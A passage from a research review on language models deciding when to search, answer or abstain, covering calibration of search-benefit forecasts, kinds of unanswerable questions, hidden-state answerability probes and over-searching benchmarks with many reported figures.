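The last term is the average of p0(1 − p0) and p1(1 − p1), which no forecast can remove.

Suppose the true probability of a correct answer is 0.3 without a search and 0.9 with one, and the forecast is 0.6 in both cases. The average forecast is exactly right, but the forecast gain from searching is 0 when the true gain is 0.6. The error in the gain adds 0.36/4 = 0.09 to the Brier error, and chance adds 0.15, for a total of 0.24. Forecasts of 0 and 0.6 give the correct gain, but their average is too low by 0.3, which also adds 0.09 and results in the same total. Brier error alone therefore can't show whether forecasts estimate the benefit of searching correctly.

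### What calibration learned

The recalibrated forecasts had a Brier error of 0.1797, 16.2% lower than the 0.2145 from forecasting each option's average success rate for every question. The improvement in level accounted for 99.9% of this reduction. Most of it came from recognising which kinds of question are hard, since forecasts based only on question type achieved 88.9% of the same improvement.

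The 99.9% figure depends on the comparison with average success rates. Recalibration reduced the mean squared error of the predicted gains from 0.0772 for the raw forecasts to 0.0459, but predicting the average gain for every question gives an error of 0.0460. Recalibration removed the misleading variation in the raw forecasts without adding any useful information about which questions benefit from search.

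The best predictor fitted on the 120 questions used the dataset and the number of facts a question requires, and it explained only 1.5% of the variance in gains. For most of the others, the variance explained was indistinguishable from zero. The researchers then trained simple regressions on up to 1,100 questions, with the same model and search tool as the test. A regression on the two stated probabilities explained 0.27% of the variance, and adding features such as question length raised this to 0.72%. A regression based on the text did no better than a constant.

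These results differ less from those of Sah and colleagues than they may seem to. Sah and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.154 between low confidence and search benefit, which accounts for only about 2.4% of the variance in ranks. They also measured search benefit from single runs, and the noise in those runs would weaken any correlation.

The way answers are graded can also affect the conclusion. In a separate experiment with 320 questions, the choice was whether to run a search that the agent had already written. Recalibrated forecasts predicted the gain from searching better than a constant when a model graded the answers by meaning, but worse under exact match.

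### Who could collect the 2.49 points?

Predicting the gain from searching is useful only if it leads to better decisions. To test this, Ning and colleagues subtracted a penalty for token use from each answer's score. The main penalty was half a percentage point per 1,000 tokens. Searching used about 7,000 extra tokens in a small development sample, so a search is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right answer by roughly 3.5 percentage points. The average gain exceeds that threshold, but many questions gain less.

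The researchers built a selector that uses two graded runs of each option to pick the one that did better after the token charge, and they scored it on the other two runs. It scored 2.49 points higher than the best policy that treats every question alike. Almost all of this advantage came from using each question's gain from search. With those gains and an average token charge, the advantage was still 2.48 points, but with only each question's token charge it was 0.68, which is indistinguishable from zero. The selector did better by skipping searches that helped too little to justify their token charge. It did not find more right answers, since it did slightly worse than always searching when tokens were free.

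A system facing a new question could not collect those points this way, because the selector needs the correct answer to grade four extra runs. The calculation also deducts nothing for those runs. The figure is more useful as a target for predictors. Two runs of each option give only a rough estimate of the gain, so a perfect predictor would be expected to do at least as well if nothing were deducted for running it.

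The researchers also tested a rule that a real system could use. The model answers twice without searching, and the system searches only if the answers differ. The two answers agreed on 65% of questions. Compared with always searching, the rule saved 3,451 tokens per question, but the preliminary answers used 2,210, so the net saving was 1,241 tokens, equivalent to 0.62 points. Accuracy fell by 1.87 points, so the rule was 1.25 points worse overall.

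The test slightly understates the rule's performance, because the rule generates a third answer even when the first two agree. Returning the agreed answer immediately would save about 700 more tokens per question, or roughly 0.36 points.

### Learning from the outcome of an intervention

Zhang and colleagues show that training on the right target can help a great deal. On the household tasks, they changed only what the predictor learned to predict, keeping the same 26 input features, type of predictor and method of choosing thresholds.

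| Target of the predictor | Regret |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent will fail if it continues | 0.513 |
| Value of handing over minus value of continuing | 0.152 |
| Value of handing over | 0.094 |
| Value of handing over and value of continuing, as two outputs | 0.069 |

The ordinary failure score predicted failure fairly well in the main experiments, with an AUROC of 0.74 and good calibration. But when the score was above 0.7, handing over was the best action in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%, because the expert could rescue some tasks and not others. Both kinds of task were mixed together across the same range of scores, so no threshold could separate them.

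Continuing, handing over and quitting resemble answering, searching and abstaining. Using only the difference between the two values probably worked less well than using both because the difference can't show when quitting is best, just as p1 − p0 can't show when to abstain. The last row of the table uses a different decision rule because a rule with two thresholds on one score can't take two outputs.

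The advantage persisted in a test on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 replacing the idealised expert. The researchers compared the failure score with a controller that used the features directly and was trained on the outcomes of handing over. The controller handed over fewer tasks (35% compared with 48%), yet more tasks succeeded (45% compared with 37%).

On HotpotQA, however, a similar controller reduced regret by only 0.019, which was not statistically significant. The intervention was to have the same model check its answer and try again, without searching. The reduction stayed small even when the researchers replaced that check with the correct answer, which suggests that the failure score already contained most of the information needed for the decision. The household result therefore doesn't show that training would work equally well for search.

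### Training a model to choose

In *CoBRA*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to search. They made two versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, one that never searches and one that always does, and ran both on every training question. They scored each run on correctness minus a penalty for searching, and used the difference between the two scores to label each question as better with a search, better without one, or unclear. They trained a third version on the clear cases, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for making the choice that did better in further paired attempts.

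The trained model skipped the search on only 1.2% of the questions that were better with one, and searched on 16.4% of those that were better without. These error rates are much lower than the results of *SearchHorizonBench* would suggest. However, TriviaQA had many more of the questions that were better with a search, and 2WikiMultiHopQA had many more of those that were better without. A model could therefore score well by recognising the style of a question, without being able to tell which TriviaQA questions need a search. The labels also came from a single run of each version, so some of them reflect chance.

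The model also searched often, making about one search per question on the unclear questions, although the version that never searches already got 90% of them right. Removing the reward for the better choice lowered accuracy from 54.2% to 48.2%, but it also cut searches per question from 1.17 to 0.64. With the paper's penalty of 0.1 per search subtracted from accuracy, the reward improved the result by only 0.007.

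In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's activations already contain information about when a tool would help. They distinguish need, whether the model would do badly without a tool, from utility, how much the tool changes its score. They trained hidden-state classifiers for both on six open models, using web search and a calculator as the tools. The need classifiers were usually more accurate than the models' own reports. The utility classifiers were unreliable, and telling the model about the tool did not consistently help. Wu et al. attribute this difference to the fact that utility also depends on what the tool returns and how well the model uses it.

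Need is still informative, because a search can't improve an answer that is already perfect. In one test, GPT-OSS-120B described people and things mentioned in real chats. Searching improved 44% of the 350 descriptions that were inaccurate or only partly accurate, and it made 32% of the other 150 worse. When the number of searches was limited, using them on the questions the need classifier scored highest usually worked better than letting the models choose. For one Qwen model allowed to search on 40% of questions, the average score rose from 0.74 to 0.78. The comparison favors the classifier, however, because the model's own searches were used up in the order the questions arrived instead of being saved for the most promising ones.

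### Predicting after the search

Search benefit is easier to predict after the search results are available. Dado and colleagues distinguish predictors that use only the question and statistics about the document collection, those that also use the retrieved passages, and those that also use the answer.

In *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025) trained a small network to score passages by how useful they are to a particular model. They had the model answer each training question from one passage at a time. The network's training target averaged one score for whether the answer was right and another for how strongly the passage supported it. For a question about who sings a duet with Reba McEntire, a passage naming Linda Davis scored 4.1, and two passages that led the model to wrong answers scored about −3.9.

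The highest score among the retrieved passages then served as the confidence in the final answer. It identified wrong answers about as well as, or better than, methods that sample many answers, and it used much less computation. But the target measures success with the passage, not improvement over the closed-book answer. A page confirming that Paris is the capital of France would presumably get a high score, even though the model didn't need it. The score is therefore closer to an estimate of p1 made after a search, and a system would still need p0 to decide whether the passage had helped.

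Even at this stage, improvement is harder to predict than success. *Predicting Partial Answer Quality and Utility in Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) studied agents that search several times. For one agent, the best predictor of an intermediate answer's quality had a correlation of 0.438 with the true value, while the best predictor of the change in quality from one step to the next had a correlation of 0.321. The paper's explanation is that a change depends on the previous answer as well as the new one. Still, a correlation of 0.321 corresponds to about 10% of the variance, far more than the predictors in *SearchHorizonBench* explained before the first search.

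Some methods use the value of a search only to guide training. In *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Gungordu and colleagues (2026) rate retrieved text by how new it is and how much it helps. During training, a controller uses these ratings to send the model messages to stop searching, continue, or read a passage in more detail. The decision to continue also uses the correct answer, which is unavailable in real use, so the researchers gradually withdraw the controller. A model with 3 billion parameters averaged 41.1% accuracy over seven datasets, compared with 38.0% without the stop and continue messages. The trained model may have learned something about when a search is worthwhile, but it doesn't produce a checkable estimate of the benefit.

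### Unpredictable, or poorly predicted so far?

For a given model and search tool, some questions benefit more from search than others. Ning and colleagues still found this variation after removing the noise between runs, and their selector could use the remaining variation after two runs of each option.

At least a little of the benefit should be predictable from p0 alone, because the benefit can't exceed 1 − p0. A perfect estimate of p0 would rule out large gains on questions that the model nearly always gets right. The poor results may therefore partly reflect weak inputs. The model stated its probabilities with reasoning switched off, and the regressions used those probabilities, simple features of the text, or the output of a small text encoder. No regression used the answering model's internal activations. Wu and colleagues did use activations, but only from the last token in the last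 layer, and they describe their results as a lower bound on what such classifiers can do.

A model's activations may show that it doesn't know who won an award, but they don't show whether a particular index contains a page about the winner. A predictor could learn this from past searches on the same topic. In *SearchHorizonBench*, the test and training questions shared no supporting pages, and the search tool covered the web. This split prevents predictors from remembering the relevant pages, but it also removes much of the history that a real service could use. A company whose document store covers only its own products could probably learn which topics are worth searching from a modest number of examples, much as a small network learned when to defer to the image classifier that specialised in dogs.

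A system could also run a search that takes little compute and use the search tool's similarity scores. In *Know Before You Fetch*, these scores sometimes predicted the benefit of reading more passages when closed-book confidence didn't. None of these studies has combined such scores with the model's activations and tested the combination against benefits measured over repeated runs. Without such a test, it is hard to tell how much of the unexplained variation is unpredictable.

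## Is "I do not know" the same as "there is no answer"?

The questions in the search experiments described so far had answers. If some questions have none, a p0 close to zero is ambiguous even when the estimate is perfect, because the model may lack a fact that a search would find, or there may be nothing to find.

### Five meanings of "unanswerable"

Researchers call questions unanswerable for at least five different reasons.

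| Reason | Example | Good reply | Could a search help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows | Are we alone in the universe? | Explain that the question is open | Only by checking that it is still open |
| False premise | What is Singapore's biggest volcano called? | Point out that Singapore has no volcanoes | Yes, by exposing the mistake |
| Underspecified | How much prednisone should I give my dog at 5 mg/kg? | Ask what the dog weighs | No, the weight isn't online |
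| Missing from a supplied document | What style followed Early Gothic? (The passage stops at Early Gothic.) | Explain that the passage doesn't cover it | Yes, by finding another document |
| Missing from the training data | Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010? (Suppose no training document names the winner.) | Search, or admit to not knowing | Yes, if the fact is recorded anywhere |

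The question about the universe comes from SelfAware, a dataset that Yin, Sun and colleagues collected from sites such as Quora for *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023). The dog example is from Kirichenko and colleagues, and the architecture question is from SQuAD 2.0, which pairs questions with Wikipedia passages. Kusuma, Qorib and Ng mention the volcano in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) and use the last meaning in their experiments.

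Under the earlier definition of answerability, only the first three kinds of question are unanswerable. Someone could correctly answer the other two, and the label describes a passage or a model's training instead of the question. Yin and colleagues make this point about SQuAD 2.0, whose unanswerable questions can become answerable with more information. Questions of the first and third kinds can also become answerable, if someone settles the open problem or the dog's owner supplies the weight.

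Kirichenko and colleagues add two more kinds of question. Subjective questions depend on personal views, and stale questions have answers that have changed since the model was trained. A model should search when a question is stale, but their benchmark, AbstentionBench, counts abstention as the right response.

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out that AbstentionBench sorts its questions into two classes, answerable and unanswerable. The model trained in that paper abstains on the benchmark with the fixed phrase "I don't know". That reply gets full credit on the dog question, although asking for the weight would be much more useful. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses an automated grader that accepts either a plain refusal or a correction when a premise is false. These scores show whether a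 model avoids a direct answer, but not whether its reply suits the reason for avoiding one.

### When a search exposes the mistake

*CREPE* (2022) found false premises in 25% of questions from online forums. It argues that such questions can be answered by identifying the false premise and correcting it.

A search may make it possible to correct a false premise, as with the question about Einstein's second Nobel Prize. But a search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that the premise is false, because the index may lack the right page. A system that rejects a question before searching needs some other way to detect a false premise.

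Telling the model to look for false premises doesn't solve this. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested this approach with Llama 3.1 8B on 240 CREPE questions, half of which had false premises. With an ordinary prompt, the model never explicitly challenged a false premise. When told to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of them, but it also challenged 57% of the questions without false premises. In one case, it wrongly objected that Neosporin is not an antibiotic.

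Wagner then used a hidden-state classifier to choose which 35% of the questions would get the extra instruction. The model challenged 42% of false premises and 14% of sound questions, compared with 26% and 20% when the questions were chosen at random. The classifier helped the model challenge the right questions, though the model still missed more than half of the false premises.

### Confidence errs in both directions

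A model can give a high probability to the obvious continuation of a flawed question. A model asked when Einstein won his second Nobel Prize might confidently answer 1922, because he received the 1921 prize that year. A model can also be very unsure of a fact that is on record, as with the award question.

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports that a language model running on users' own devices made up answers to 69.1% of 110 questions with false premises. It wrongly declined only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions. On factual questions, its confidence stayed near 100% almost regardless of accuracy. Other small models made up answers to far fewer of the false-premise questions, about 26% for a Gemma model and 13% for a Llama model, so a high rate of made-up answers isn't inevitable at that size.

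Kusuma and colleagues studied the opposite problem, using Pythia, a model whose training data is public. They call a question answerable if a training document directly contains the information needed to answer it, and unanswerable otherwise. To classify TriviaQA questions, they searched the training data by keyword and by meaning, and had another language model judge whether the documents contained the answer. When they plotted the probabilities that the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model gave its outputs, the distributions for answerable and unanswerable questions were nearly indistinguishable.

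Pythia's confidence may still help predict which answers are right. With an ordinary prompt, the model got only 31.3% of the answerable questions right, so low confidence would be appropriate for most of them. A fact can be in the training data without the model being able to recall it. Errors in the labels may also hide some of the difference, since the judging model agreed with human annotators only 82.8% of the time.

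The same paper criticises an earlier method that treats a question as unanswerable unless the model gets it right every time. Of the questions that this method would label unanswerable, 94.7% had answers in the training data. The share is the same for the whole test set (10,672 of 11,266 questions), which suggests that inconsistent answers are almost no help in predicting whether the training data contained the fact.

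### Can a model name the reason?

A system could avoid the problem if the model could distinguish a flawed question from a gap in its own knowledge. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 18 models in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*. Each model had to answer, report a problem with the question or report a limit of its own. A problem with the question suggests asking for clarification, while a limit of the model suggests using a tool such as search.

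For the knowledge part of the test, the answerable questions were hard ones that normally require searching, and the unanswerable ones came from SelfAware. The researchers computed an F1 score for each kind of blame, combining the share of cases the model finds with the share of its labels that are right. They gave equal weight to the unanswerable questions and the answerable ones the model failed.

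| Model | F1 for blaming the question (%) | F1 for blaming its own limits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.2 | 66.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.2 | 67.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0 | 29.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, without extended reasoning | 69.8 | 4.0 |
| Always blaming the question | 66.7 | 0 |

The last row is calculated from the formulas, not measured on a model. A model that labeled every question unanswerable would find all the unanswerable cases, and half of its labels would be right after weighting, so its F1 would be 66.7%. The scores in the first column are therefore much less impressive than they seem, and Qwen3-8B barely beats this trivial strategy.

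A low score in the second column can have two causes. The model may label a question unanswerable when the model itself is just unable to answer it, or it may give a wrong answer with no sign of uncertainty. Both are bad for a system that uses the label to decide when to search, but they need different fixes.

Models that reason at length before answering often did worse. On the mathematics questions, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 0% for recognising its own limits, compared with 84.8% for the ordinary version. Ren and colleagues suggest that training on solvable problems may lead a model to assume that a solution exists and, when it can't find one, to attribute the failure to the question. The models tested are no longer the strongest available, so these results may not hold for current ones.

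### Answerability in the activations

A model's internal activations may contain better information than its reply when the reply gives the wrong reason or none. Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) provided early evidence for this in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*. They gave three models questions from SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions and MuSiQue, with passages that did or didn't contain the answer. For each model and dataset, they trained a linear classifier on 800 examples, using the last layer's activations for the first word of the reply.

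These classifiers identified unanswerable questions with F1 scores of 75.5% to 90.4%. The models' own replies scored 5.7% to 46.3%, because the models usually answered anyway. Mentioning in the prompt that a question might be unanswerable raised the replies' scores to between 54.1% and 92.3%. On SQuAD 2.0, this worked about as well as the classifier or slightly better, so much of the original failure came from not telling the models that they could decline.

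The classifiers also worked on the other datasets, though less well. To test whether the models use this information, the researchers removed the part of one model's activations that separated the two classes. The model's F1 on SQuAD 2.0 fell from 50.1% to 31.2%, which suggests that the information affects its replies.

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, used a simpler classifier. They averaged a model's activations over unanswerable questions and subtracted the average over answerable ones, which gave a direction pointing towards the unanswerable questions. They computed one direction for each layer and each of several positions in the prompt, then chose the one that did most to make the model reply "unanswerable" when added to its activations. A new question's score is how far its activations lie along that direction.

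The tests used Llama 3 8B, Gemma 3 12B and four datasets that pair questions with passages. Within a dataset, the direction's average F1 scores for the two models were 83.7% and 82.4%, slightly below a trained classifier's 86.5% and 87.8%. On new datasets, the share of unanswerable questions detected fell by an average of 7.4% for the direction and 30.2% for the classifier. MuSiQue was an exception, where the classifier transferred better.

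Thresholds transferred less well than the directions. On SelfAware, which has no passages to check, the directions had F1 scores of 46–57% with their original thresholds and 71–79% with thresholds chosen for that dataset. On CREPE's false premises, new thresholds raised the scores from 36–46% to 59–62%. A developer with labelled examples from the new setting might therefore still get only a weak detector of false premises.

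It is also unclear whether the direction represents answerability or just a tendency to abstain. The researchers chose it for its effect on the word "unanswerable". Adding it at the strongest setting made the models decline 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. If it made the models recognise missing information, one might expect a larger difference between these rates.

### Do classifiers survive a change of domain?

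In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) tested whether a classifier trained on one kind of unanswerable question also works on other kinds. They used six open models and six datasets, two for each kind: mathematics problems that omit a quantity, questions about a passage that omits the answer, and questions that nobody can answer. They trained the classifier on one dataset and applied it unchanged to another.

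| Trained on → tested on | AUROC across the six models |
|---|---|
| One mathematics dataset → the other | 0.77–0.97 |
| One passage dataset → the other | 0.77–0.90 |
| SelfAware → mathematics problems with missing information (SUM) | 0.46–0.57 |

The classifiers therefore transferred well when the reason stayed the same. Transfer between mathematics and passages varied greatly with the layer used. With one choice of layer, AUROCs between mathematics and SQuAD 2.0 ranged from 0.38 to 0.94. An AUROC below 0.5 means the classifier tended to rank the questions in the wrong order.

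Wording is a serious confound in the last row, which might otherwise suggest that models represent "nobody knows" separately from "something is missing". SelfAware takes its answerable questions from factual quizzes and its unanswerable ones from internet forums, so the two groups are worded differently. A simple classifier that sees only the words separated them with an AUROC of 0.94. It did just as well on KUQ, the other dataset of questions nobody can answer, which *Knowledge of Knowledge* (2023) introduced. When trained on one dataset and tested on the other, it still reached 0.89 to 0.91. Transfer between SelfAware and KUQ is therefore weak evidence of a shared concept of the unknowable.

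Kamiński and colleagues tried to remove the part of the activations that the wording could predict. The SelfAware classifiers still worked within their own dataset, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.92, so they had learned more than wording. But their AUROCs on the mathematics problems rose to between 0.53 and 0.80, which weakens the case for a separate representation. The researchers consider the question unresolved.

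The evidence on missing information is cleaner because the study's version of MuSiQue includes each question twice, once with the necessary passage and once with a similar passage that lacks the answer. A classifier therefore can't infer the label from the question's wording. The word classifier performed at chance, with an AUROC of 0.48, while the hidden-state classifiers worked well.

Conversations were harder. The researchers built 423 conversations in which a user reveals a task's requirements one at a time, then tested whether a classifier trained on single questions could detect when the model had enough information. It signalled one or two turns too early in 74% to 98% of conversations. Classifiers trained on the conversations did well, but no better than one given only the user's words.

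Using the classifier to decide when to abstain on single questions raised correct behaviour by 15 to 21 percentage points over the unaided models. A one-line instruction to abstain when unsure beat the classifier by 5 to 9 points. The threshold was again a problem. For two models, the classifier made the system abstain on 94% to 99% of mathematics problems and on no SQuAD 2.0 questions, although it usually ranked questions better than chance within each dataset.

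### Measuring both on the same questions

A classifier that predicts answerability from a model's activations might be detecting that the model is unsure of its answer, which would also separate many answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Its success therefore doesn't show that answerability is distinct from confidence. Testing whether they are distinct requires measuring both on the same questions, with the answerable ones divided into those the model gets right and those it gets wrong.

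Wagner tested two pairs of classifiers on five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters, using up to 300 SelfAware questions for each model. In each pair, one classifier predicted whether the model would answer an answerable question correctly, and the other predicted whether the question was answerable. One pair used two measures of answer confidence: the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, and how evenly the model spread probability over possible first tokens. The other pair used hidden activations from before the answer.

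| Information used | AUROC for right answers | AUROC for answerability |
|---|---|---|
| Answer confidence | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Hidden activations | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 |

The confidence scores may still have predicted correctness well, despite their low figures for answerability. A score that is 1 for every right answer and 0 for everything else ranks every correctly answered question above every unanswerable one, but it ties the answerable questions the model got wrong with the unanswerable ones. If the model gets a share a of the answerable questions right, the AUROC for answerability is a + (1 − a)/2, or (1 + a)/2. These models got 28% to 42% right, so even a score that predicted correctness perfectly would reach only 0.64 to 0.71.

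The more useful comparison is between unanswerable questions and answerable ones that the model gets wrong, because a search could help only with the second group. On Gemma 2 2B, average confidence was 0.77 for right answers, −0.23 for wrong answers and −0.05 for unanswerable questions, in standardised units. The model was no less confident on unanswerable questions than on those it got wrong. The answerability scores averaged 0.90, 0.86 and −0.90 for the same groups, so they separated unanswerable questions from answerable ones the model got wrong, which the confidence scores did not do.

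When Wagner retrained the classifier without any wrongly answered questions, it still separated those questions from unanswerable ones, with AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.98. This suggests that the classifier didn't group right and wrong answers together just because its training labels did.

The hidden-state classifier may still be relying on wording, since a classifier that saw only the words of the SelfAware questions had an AUROC of 0.87 for answerability. The comparison also gives the hidden-state classifier far more information than the two confidence measures, and it doesn't test agreement among sampled answers. It shows that a signal other than ordinary confidence can separate answerable from unanswerable questions, but not how much of that signal comes from the model detecting that a question has no answer.

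CREPE controls for wording better because all its questions come from the same forum. The word classifier scored only 0.59. Raw confidence was close to chance at 0.49 to 0.58, and the best hidden-state method, which also used a difference between averages, reached 0.74 to 0.78. Asking the models directly whether a question's assumptions were sound scored at most 0.67. Hidden states therefore do carry a signal about naturally occurring false premises, but it is moderate and far weaker than the SelfAware results suggest. CREPE's long answers have no simple correctness labels, so Wagner could not repeat the comparison with wrong answers.

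On questions about invented countries, confidence separated unanswerable questions from answerable ones well, with an AUROC of 0.90, apparently because the model was less confident about unfamiliar names. Confidence is therefore a much better stand-in for answerability when the subject of an unanswerable question is unfamiliar than when the question makes a false assumption about a familiar subject.

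### Wrong answers with a right one within reach

When a model says "I don't know" to a question that has an answer, it may be able to produce the right answer on another attempt, or it may fail every time. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, separated these cases for three models on 4,000 PopQA questions. Each model gave its most probable answer and five sampled answers, with the option of replying "I don't know". The researchers counted a right answer as within reach if at least one of the six was correct.

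The definition is narrow because a right answer counts as within reach only if it appears in at least one of five samples. If a model has a 5% chance of giving the right answer each time, all five samples will miss it 77% of the time. Some answers that count as out of reach would therefore appear with more attempts. Only 33 to 71 of each model's wrong answers had a right one within reach.

They divided most of the other errors by how often the model repeated its wrong answer. An error counted as uncertain if that answer recurred in at most two of the five samples, and as confident if it recurred in at least four. They then pushed each model's activations towards "unknown", using the difference between its average activations on questions where none of its six answers was correct and on questions where at least one was.

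| Model | Rise in abstention, uncertain errors (points) | Rise in abstention, confident errors (points) | Errors corrected where a right answer was within reach (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44 | 5 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 30 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18 | 2 | 3 |

The push therefore stopped many uncertain errors but few confident ones, which a confidence threshold also tends to miss. It rarely produced the right answer. Random pushes corrected 6% to 9% of the errors where a right answer was within reach, so the corrections probably came from answers nearly tied.

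The experiment also leaves some doubt about what "unknown" means inside a model. The models had declined most of the questions they did not answer correctly, so the direction mainly separates declined questions from correctly answered ones. PopQA has a recorded answer for every question, including those the models could not answer. A search could still find that answer, but a system that treated "unknown" as "unanswerable" would not search for it.

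## What goes wrong when the three quantities are confused?

A system that confuses the three quantities may search for an answer that doesn't exist, or decline to answer a question that one search would settle. The table lists four such mistakes and what someone watching the system would notice. It leaves out searches that replace the model's correct answer with a wrong one, which can happen even when the system's estimates are good.

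| Mistake | What the system confuses | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Searching on when no answer exists | It takes an unanswerable question for a gap in its knowledge | Correct abstention falls when the model gets a search tool, or the search budget runs out with no reply |
| Declining when a search would settle the question | It takes a low p0 for a low p1 | The model abstains without searching, about as often as it does with no search tool |
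| Concluding from a failed search that no answer exists | It takes a low p1 for an unanswerable question | The model announces that nothing exists after one or two queries |
| Taking retrieved text as proof that an answer exists | It takes finding text for finding an answer | Answers copy irrelevant passages, or confidence rises whatever the passages contain |

### Searching on when no answer exists

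*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with and without a search tool on 1,188 questions. Half of the questions were unanswerable because the answer is unknown, the premise is false or essential information is missing. The researchers matched these with answerable questions of similar meaning and length. For example, they matched "How many eggs do tigers lay?" with "How many cubs does a tiger give birth to?" The models could search Wikipedia up to ten times per question, and another model judged the replies.

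With search, average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, while correct abstention on unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. These are changes of 13.3 and 7.0 percentage points; the 24.0% and 12.8% given in the paper are relative changes.

One small model, Hermes 3 3B, accounts for more than half of the fall in abstention.

| Model | Correct abstention without search (%) | With search (%) | Change (points) |
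|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 3 3B | 60.8 | 27.5 | −33.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.5 | 47.6 | −5.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.5 | 49.1 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.0 | 48.5 | −3.5 |
| o4-mini | 52.3 | 49.2 | −3.1 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 53.3 | 51.2 | −2.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 54.1 | 53.2 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 52.8 | 52.5 | −0.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 50.0 | 50.5 | +0.5 |

The figures without search average 53.6, slightly below the paper's 54.7. Excluding Hermes, the average falls only from 52.7% without search to 50.2% with it. On questions whose answer nobody knows, the other eight models abstained about as often with search (63.5%) as without it (63.1%). Their abstention fell by just under 4 points on questions with false premises and on underspecified questions. Differences of a point or two between individual models mean little, because the judging model agreed with a human on only 84 of 100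 replies.

Raising o4-mini's limit from no searches to 19 reduced correct abstention from 52.3% to 46.3%. Accuracy over both kinds of question was 57.4% with no search, about 60.9% with up to three searches and about 60.1% with up to 19. Token use per correct response rose from 722 to 9,120, counting each search as 500 tokens and each input token as a quarter of a token.

For six of the models, replacing Wikipedia with a noisy collection of web pages multiplied the cost per correct response by 3.6. This suggests that bad results led the models to search more, although longer passages would also raise the cost. Correct abstention was 50.2% with Wikipedia, 50.1% with the noisy collection and 46.5% with live web search.

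The researchers also sorted the unanswerable questions by what the searches had returned. Models abstained 89% to 99% of the time when every retrieved document indicated that the question had no answer, and 16% to 20% of the time when none did. Only 13% to 22% of the retrieved documents indicated this. However, if many sources describe a question as open, models can probably identify it as open without searching, so the documents may not fully explain the difference in abstention. When the researchers added ten documents per question explaining that the information was unavailable, abstention rose only from 50.2% to 53.8%, though many of these documents may have ranked too low to reach the models.

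### What a failed search should change

In principle, every failed search should make the next one less attractive. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) derives the size of this effect for an agent that looks through records for a missing detail. Let a be the chance that the source contains the answer, and b the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After k failures, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the next search succeeds as

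ab(1 − b)^k / (1 − a + a(1 − b)^k).

If a is 0.5 and b is 0.6, the first search has a 30% chance of success. If the searches keep failing, the chance falls to 17% for the second, 8% for the third and 4% for the fourth. Under the scoring used earlier, a right answer is worth 1 point more than abstaining and each search deducts 0.1. An agent that can't answer from memory should therefore stop after two failures. The formula holds only if the agent recognises a successful search and each attempt is independent. If the agent keeps sending nearly the same query, its chances fall faster.

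Newer models often don't stop. Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HopRefusalBench*, tested ten models on 889 questions that need two to five steps of reasoning, one of which can't be completed. A refusal counted as correct only if the model gave the right reason, asked for the missing detail or corrected the premise. The models ran without extended reasoning and could make up to eight searches. These are the results for six of them:

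| Model | Correct refusals without search (%) | Correct refusals with search (%) | Answered anyway without search (%) | Answered anyway with search (%) | Ran out of searches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28.5 | 25.2 | 68.8 | 72.7 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 41.4 | 42.9 | 52.9 | 50.6 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.6 | 26.8 | 47.4 | 46.7 | 23.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 36.8 | 24.0 | 58.7 | 39.9 | 33.9 |
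| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.6 | 17.0 | 64.2 | 35.1 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 34.4 | 16.2 | 47.2 | 26.1 | 54.8 |

Correct refusals fell in nine of the ten models, but the large falls were in models that often ran out of searches. Three models ran out on fewer than 7% of questions, and their correct refusals changed by −3.3 to +1.5 points. The other seven ran out on 23% to 55% of questions, and their correct refusals fell by 10.5 to 18.2 points. In six of those seven, made-up answers also became much less common. Searching therefore mostly replaced refusals and made-up answers with no reply.

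The test may exaggerate the problem, because the researchers did not ask for a final answer when a model ran out of searches. Some models might have refused correctly if asked. But among runs that ended with a reply and had produced enough evidence to refuse, between 12% and 58% kept searching after finding that evidence, depending on the model.

### Declining when a search would settle the question

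For *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, which they believed was after the models' training had ended. One question asked which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. Another 200 questions covered general knowledge. Every question included a "not enough information" option, and the models could use their vendors' search tools.

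Mistral Small gave usable replies to 191 of the news questions. It searched on only 39 of them and got 38 right. Of the other 152, it abstained on 90, answered 42 correctly and got 20 wrong. Having a search tool made little difference overall. The model's abstention rate on the news questions rose from 43% without the tool to 47% with it, and its share of correct answers rose from 39% to 42%.

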